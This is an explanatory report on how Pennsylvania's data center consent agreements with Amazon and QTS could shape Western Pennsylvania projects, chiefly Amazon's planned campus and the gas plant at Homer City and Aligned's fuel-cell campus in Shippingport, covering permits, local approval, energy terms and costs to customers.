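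Their chances are much better now that Democrats have won control of the Senate and kept the House. But Democrats still have to agree on what they want, and some would prefer a moratorium.

The House member who writes the newsletter repdanielle had several other data center bills, including one on water resources. Quigley thinks the GRID clean energy share is not ambitious and wants stronger community benefits. He also said the requirement to bring new power would work well only with legislation, more authority for the PUC and cooperation from PJM.

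A new law would not automatically change the four signed agreements. But under DEP's general model, the agency can still hold a company to any other legal requirement, so an agreement should not exempt Amazon or QTS from stricter rules that apply to every data center. If the legislature passed weaker rules, the companies would remain bound by their agreements until DEP agreed to change them.

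## What the agreements could change in Western Pennsylvania

Jad reported on December 4 that the agreements could set the standard for Amazon's future projects in Western Pennsylvania. Amazon already had one under review there, a plan to build 36 data centers on the grounds of a former coal plant near Homer City, in Indiana County, about an hour east of Pittsburgh. DEP has not announced a consent agreement for them.

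QTS does not appear to have announced a project in Western Pennsylvania. Its flagship campus, in Salem Township, covers about 1,700 acres, according to the Office of Senator McCormick's *2025 PA Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The main western projects

Amazon confirmed in early August that it was talking to Homer City Redevelopment, the owner of the Homer City site, according to local radio station WDAD's *Amazon Considering Homer City Redevelopment Site for Possible AI Data Center* (2026). The county received Amazon's plan on August 28, ten days after Shapiro signed the executive order. Homer City Redevelopment is also building a 4,500-megawatt gas plant on the property.

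The other large project is in Shippingport, a borough in Beaver County, northwest of Pittsburgh. Aligned Data Centers plans to build Project Phoenix, a 2,000-megawatt campus, on the site of the former Bruce Mansfield coal plant. Aligned would make its own electricity with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into power through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells* (2026).

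| | Amazon, Homer City | Homer City gas plant | Aligned, Shippingport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 buildings on about 1,100 acres | 4,500 megawatts | About 2,000 megawatts |
| Power source | FirstEnergy, backed by the new gas plant | Seven gas turbines | Gas fuel cells on the site |
| Local approval | County decision due by January 12, 2027 | Under construction | Unclear |
| DEP permits | Amazon plans to seek them between 2026 and 2031 | Air permit approved in November 2025; wastewater decision due by the end of 2026 | DEP intends to approve the air permit |
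| Consent agreement | None announced | Probably not required | None announced |

Developers have also proposed data centers on old industrial land in Springdale, Allegheny County, and Upper Burrell, Westmoreland County. Both proposals predate the order, but the order would apply to any DEP permits the developers had not sought by August 18.

No western developer appears to have publicly refused to sign, and it is unclear whether DEP is negotiating with any of them.

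### The power plant that applied before the order

Homer City Redevelopment wants to discharge up to 6.8 million gallons a day of used cooling water from its gas plant into Blacklick Creek. It applied to do so on February 20, 2026, and applied to renew its discharge permit on May 1, according to Pennsylvania's list of the plant's permits.

Both dates fall before August 18, so the order's permit rules do not apply to either application. The company doesn't need a consent agreement, and DEP doesn't have to wait for the county's vote on the data centers. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Gas Plant Wastewater Permit Draws Fire at DEP Hearing* (2026) reported that DEP said it would decide before the current permit expires at the end of December, so DEP could approve the discharge while the county is still considering Amazon's plan.

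The plant would probably have been exempt from the order even if its owner had applied later. It has a different owner from the data centers and will also supply the grid, so it seems to fit the exemption for related infrastructure in Robinson's slides. However, the order covers applications "in connection with a data center project," which could include a plant on a data center campus.

The plant still has to meet ordinary pollution laws. *DEP gives preliminary nod to $10B Homer City plant* (Napsha, 2025) reported that DEP proposed 53 conditions for the plant's air permit. DEP later approved the permit, and opponents are challenging it.

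Those opponents have to challenge the project one permit at a time. DEP reviews each regulated activity separately and does not rule on a data center project as a whole, according to *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development* (Pennsylvania DEP, 2026). For example, DEP can't use a wastewater hearing to reject the plant over its greenhouse gas emissions.

### The data centers that still need permits

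Amazon's own buildings are in a different position. The company was still only in talks over the site in early August, and it planned to spend the next five years applying for permits. Amazon Data Services' *Project Narrative* (2026), which the company filed with the county, divides the campus into six sites:

| Site | Permitting | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Rura | August 2026 – September 2027 | December 2026 – November 2030 |
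| West | August 2026 – September 2027 | December 2026 – January 2032 |
| Harvey/Gaston | December 2026 – April 2027 | December 2027 – April 2030 |
| Bruner | January 2027 – January 2028 | February 2028 – June 2032 |
| Green | January 2027 – January 2028 | February 2028 – September 2030 |
| Helen | January 2031 – December 2031 | January 2032 – June 2036 |

The first construction date now looks too early because DEP can't issue Amazon a new permit until the project has its local approvals, and the county may take until January 12. Some site work might go ahead under permits that Homer City Redevelopment already holds. The state's permit list includes blasting maps for the Rura and West fields, which have the same names as the first two sites in Amazon's schedule.

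The schedule also works only if Amazon signs a consent agreement. At Rura and West, Amazon wants to start building nine months before it expects to have all its permits, so it needs DEP to issue them one at a time. If Amazon refused to sign and DEP counted the six sites as one project, DEP might not issue the first permit until Amazon submitted the last site's applications in 2031. Amazon would presumably ask DEP to treat each site separately, but even then, by Amazon's own dates, it could not start work at Rura until September 2027.

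Companies also have a tax reason to sign, because the state sales tax exemption now requires a consent agreement. Amazon told the county that it does not expect to seek any reduction in its property tax assessments, but that statement does not cover the sales tax exemption.

### Who has the local veto at Homer City

The county planning commission, not the two townships that would host the campus, is reviewing Amazon's plan. The Indiana County Office of Planning & Development counts October 14 as the official filing date, which gives the commission 90 days from October 15 to decide.

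The commission is applying the county's subdivision and land development ordinance, which covers matters such as lots, parking, sidewalks and open space. Ordinances like this usually give officials much less freedom than zoning does to keep a data center out of a location. If Amazon's plan meets the rules, the commission may have little legal basis for rejecting it. The local veto that Shapiro promised could therefore be weaker here than in a township with strict zoning.

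The county has some bargaining power because Amazon wants exceptions to the ordinance. Four of the six sites straddle the line between Center and Black Lick townships, and Amazon needs a waiver to put lots and buildings across it. Amazon also wants to leave out most sidewalks and to pay the county the market value of 34 acres instead of providing open space.

The commission is considering only a preliminary plan for the whole campus. Amazon must later submit a final plan for each site, and DEP could wait for that plan before issuing the site's permits. But in Salem Township, DEP treated approval of Amazon's master plan as enough for the project to move forward. Amazon could ask for the same treatment in Indiana County.

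### Gas plants and the energy terms

Western Pennsylvania's former coal plant sites suit data centers because they are large and close to the state's gas fields, and many have connections to high-voltage lines and rights to draw river water. A developer that builds a gas plant on one of these sites could meet the requirement for new capacity more easily than one in the Philadelphia suburbs, but would still need clean energy from elsewhere.

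Amazon told the county that it would buy electricity from FirstEnergy, "supported by" the new gas plant. Baxtel's *Amazon*, an industry directory page, lists FirstEnergy's subsidiary Penelec as the site's utility. Amazon would probably need a separate contract with the plant's owner to show that it had secured new capacity.

DEP would also have to decide whether the plant counts as new. The plant's contractor had been working for about ten months when Amazon confirmed its interest, so one could argue that the plant was going ahead anyway. But the developer planned it for data centers from the start and is still seeking a federal loan guarantee, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026). A contract with Amazon could make the plant easier to finance, so DEP would have good reason to accept it as new supply.

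The plant should start producing power before Amazon's data centers open, which is better for other customers than the usual order, in which the data center opens first. The developer hopes to produce the plant's first power in early 2028, and Amazon does not expect to finish any of its six sites until April 2030, though some buildings will probably open before their whole site is complete.

The clean energy share would be harder to meet. Aligned's fuel cells would run on natural gas, which probably would not count as clean unless the company captured the carbon. If the Shippingport campus drew 80 percent of 2,000 megawatts on average, its 32 percent share would be:

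2,000 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours × 0.32 = about 4.5 million megawatt-hours a year

A plant would have to produce 512 megawatts around the clock to supply that much. If DEP counts existing nuclear plants, Aligned could try to buy the power from the Beaver Valley plant, which is also in Shippingport. Otherwise, Aligned would have to get new clean power on a scale that few developers in the state have attempted, or make the template's alternative payments.

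All of this depends on whether Aligned signs, and it may not need to sign to get its air permit. DEP gave notice on October 31 that it intended to approve the permit. Aligned probably applied before August 18, since DEP took about seven months to approve Amazon's second set of generators in Falls Township. If so, DEP could issue the permit under the old rules, though Aligned would still need to sign to get the sales tax exemption and the quicker route for any later permits.

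### What kind of precedent the agreements set

The December agreements are contracts that bind Amazon and QTS at four sites. They set no legal precedent because no court has considered them. Under the executive order that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office published, each agreement is "project-specific," so Amazon's promises in Kline Township give Indiana County no rights. At Homer City, DEP can ask for more than Amazon promised in Kline Township, and Amazon can offer less.

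The agreements are more important as a precedent for negotiations, as Bockis and colleagues expected. Amazon will find it hard to argue, a few months later, that terms it accepted in December are unworkable. It has already told Indiana County that it will develop a community benefit agreement "consistent with Governor Shapiro's GRID standards," though it did not mention the clean energy share.

But the precedent also helps Amazon. If DEP asked for the template's penalty of at least $25,000 per megawatt at Homer City, Amazon could point out that DEP had settled for a flat $25,000 a day at four other sites. The state may find it as hard as Amazon does to back away from the terms of the first agreements.

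The best model for Homer City is probably Kline Township, because Amazon agreed to bring new power there. The $300 million arrangement for Salem and Falls townships depended on contracts that Amazon already had. Unless Amazon has an undisclosed earlier contract for Homer City, it has a much weaker case for paying money instead of bringing power.

Several of the other terms would be too weak for a campus this large if DEP simply copied them:

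- **Penalties.** At 225,000 square feet each, 36 buildings would have about 8.1 million square feet of floor space, four times as much as Amazon's Falls Township campus. A flat $25,000 a day would be a much smaller deterrent.
- **Jobs.** Amazon expects 1,500 to 2,000 permanent jobs, with average salaries of $80,000 to $100,000. The 50-job minimum equals the peak shift that Amazon expects at a single building.
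- **Clean energy.** The signed agreements require the full 32 percent in 2036, the year Amazon plans to finish its last building at Homer City. Most of the campus would open before then, so the lower percentages for earlier years would matter more.

DEP could fix the first two by tying the penalty to megawatts and the jobs minimum to the number of buildings. The county can also negotiate. It now knows that Amazon paid Schuylkill County $15.5 million, and it is considering a project that Amazon would expand for ten years.

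QTS's agreement is a better guide than Amazon's to what Aligned will do, because QTS and Aligned both lease data centers to others. But QTS agreed to use new power generation without saying publicly what kind, while Aligned has already chosen gas.

### What western officials, unions and residents want

County officials welcomed the power plant before Amazon was involved. "It is going to be an economic boost," Indiana County Commissioner R. Michael Keith said in April 2025 (Napsha, *Homer City site*, 2025). The county has been more cautious about the data centers. The commissioners hired engineers to review Amazon's plan, and the proposed team includes specialists in noise and vibration (WDAD, *Indiana County Commissioners Approve Review Agreement for Proposed AWS Site*, 2026). Byron Stauffer, of the county planning office, stressed that accepting the plan for review did not mean approving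 it (WDAD, *Indiana County Planning Commission Accepts Proposed Amazon Data Center Plan for Review*, 2026).

State politicians from both parties have supported the redevelopment. TribLive's *Opponents of Homer City power plant and data center air concerns* named Shapiro and Joe Pittman, the Republican state senator for Indiana County, as supporters. Pittman later accused Shapiro of not being serious about data centers, but their quarrel was about the August order, not Homer City.

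The building trades unions support both western projects because of the construction work. Kevin Adkisson, of North America's Building Trades Unions, expected about 3,500 construction jobs at Homer City, and the workforce there had passed 2,000 by October, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). Union representatives, economic development groups and Brian Kennedy of the Pittsburgh Technology Council spoke in favor of Aligned's project at a DEP hearing in Shippingport on December 3. Jad (2026) reported in *As residents worry about emissions, proposed Shippingport data center seeks air quality* that many other people at the hearing opposed the air permit.

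Opposition was stronger at the October hearing on Homer City's wastewater, where all of the dozen or so speakers opposed the change. The speakers were few, and people who attend hearings are not a cross-section of a county, so it is hard to know what most residents think.

In *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), the local opposition group Concerned Residents of Western PA objects mostly to the gas plant. The group cites an analysis by the environmental law organization Earthjustice, which estimated that the plant's pollution would cause 13 to 22 premature deaths a year and that the plant would emit 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gases. The death figure is a modeled estimate from an opponent of the project, so it deserves some caution. But DEP's permit does allow the plant to emit more than 840 tons of fine particles a year.

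The new gas plant will make the air more polluted than it is now, since the coal plant closed in 2023. Amazon describes the gas plant as a move toward cleaner power, which is fair when it is compared with the coal plant.

A consent agreement with Amazon would do little about these emissions, because the plant belongs to another company. The clean energy share would require Amazon to buy some of its electricity elsewhere, but the plant could sell the unused power to other customers.

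An agreement could do more about water. The opposition group says the gas plant may withdraw up to 34 million gallons a day from Two Lick Creek and lose as much as 27 million to evaporation, not counting any extra demand from the data centers. Amazon says the whole campus will stay within the site's historic rate of withdrawal. If DEP included the December agreements' water term in an agreement for Homer City, Amazon would have to show that its water use did not harm others' supply.

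The group also says two of the planned data centers would stand in a floodway near the creek. DEP can deal with that through its ordinary permits, whether or not Amazon signs.

### What western customers would pay

Duquesne Light delivers electricity in and around Pittsburgh. FirstEnergy's utilities, including West Penn Power and Penelec, serve most of the rest of Western Pennsylvania. None of their customers will benefit directly from Amazon's $300 million, which is for PECO and PPL customers.

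Western customers get none of the money meant to make up for higher capacity costs, which would be reasonable if Amazon's eastern data centers raised costs only in the east. New local lines and substations do mostly affect nearby customers, but the price of capacity is nearly the same across PJM's territory. If Amazon's Salem and Falls campuses make capacity scarcer, western customers will therefore share the cost.

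The same arrangement spreads the benefits of a new plant. Axios' *Homer City plant will boost local power supply* (2026) reported that the plant would add electricity to the regional grid as well as serve the data centers. Its 4,500 megawatts equal about two-thirds of the shortfall in PJM's July auction, although PJM usually credits a plant with less than its full output. Much of that power could go to the grid until Amazon's buildings open, after which the surplus would shrink. A family living near the plant would get about the same relief on capacity prices as one in Philadelphia but would be exposed to much more of the plant's pollution.

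Aligned's campus could have little effect on capacity prices if its fuel cells met all its needs, but PJM would have to keep some capacity available for the campus if it relied on the grid for backup.

On delivery charges, Amazon has told Indiana County that it will pay for all the new electrical infrastructure its campus needs. A consent agreement would let DEP hold Amazon to that, but it would not settle who pays for FirstEnergy's wider grid spending. The utility has raised its multiyear investment plan to about $36 billion across its territory, according to McCormick's office, and data centers account for only part of the need.

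Western households could also pay more for heating if gas drilling doesn't keep up with demand from plants like Homer City's. Homer City Redevelopment has a $15 billion deal to buy gas from EQT, a Pittsburgh producer, and the opposition group cites an estimate that the plant will need 250 new wells every five years. The state's requirements for data centers cover the cost of electricity but not gas.
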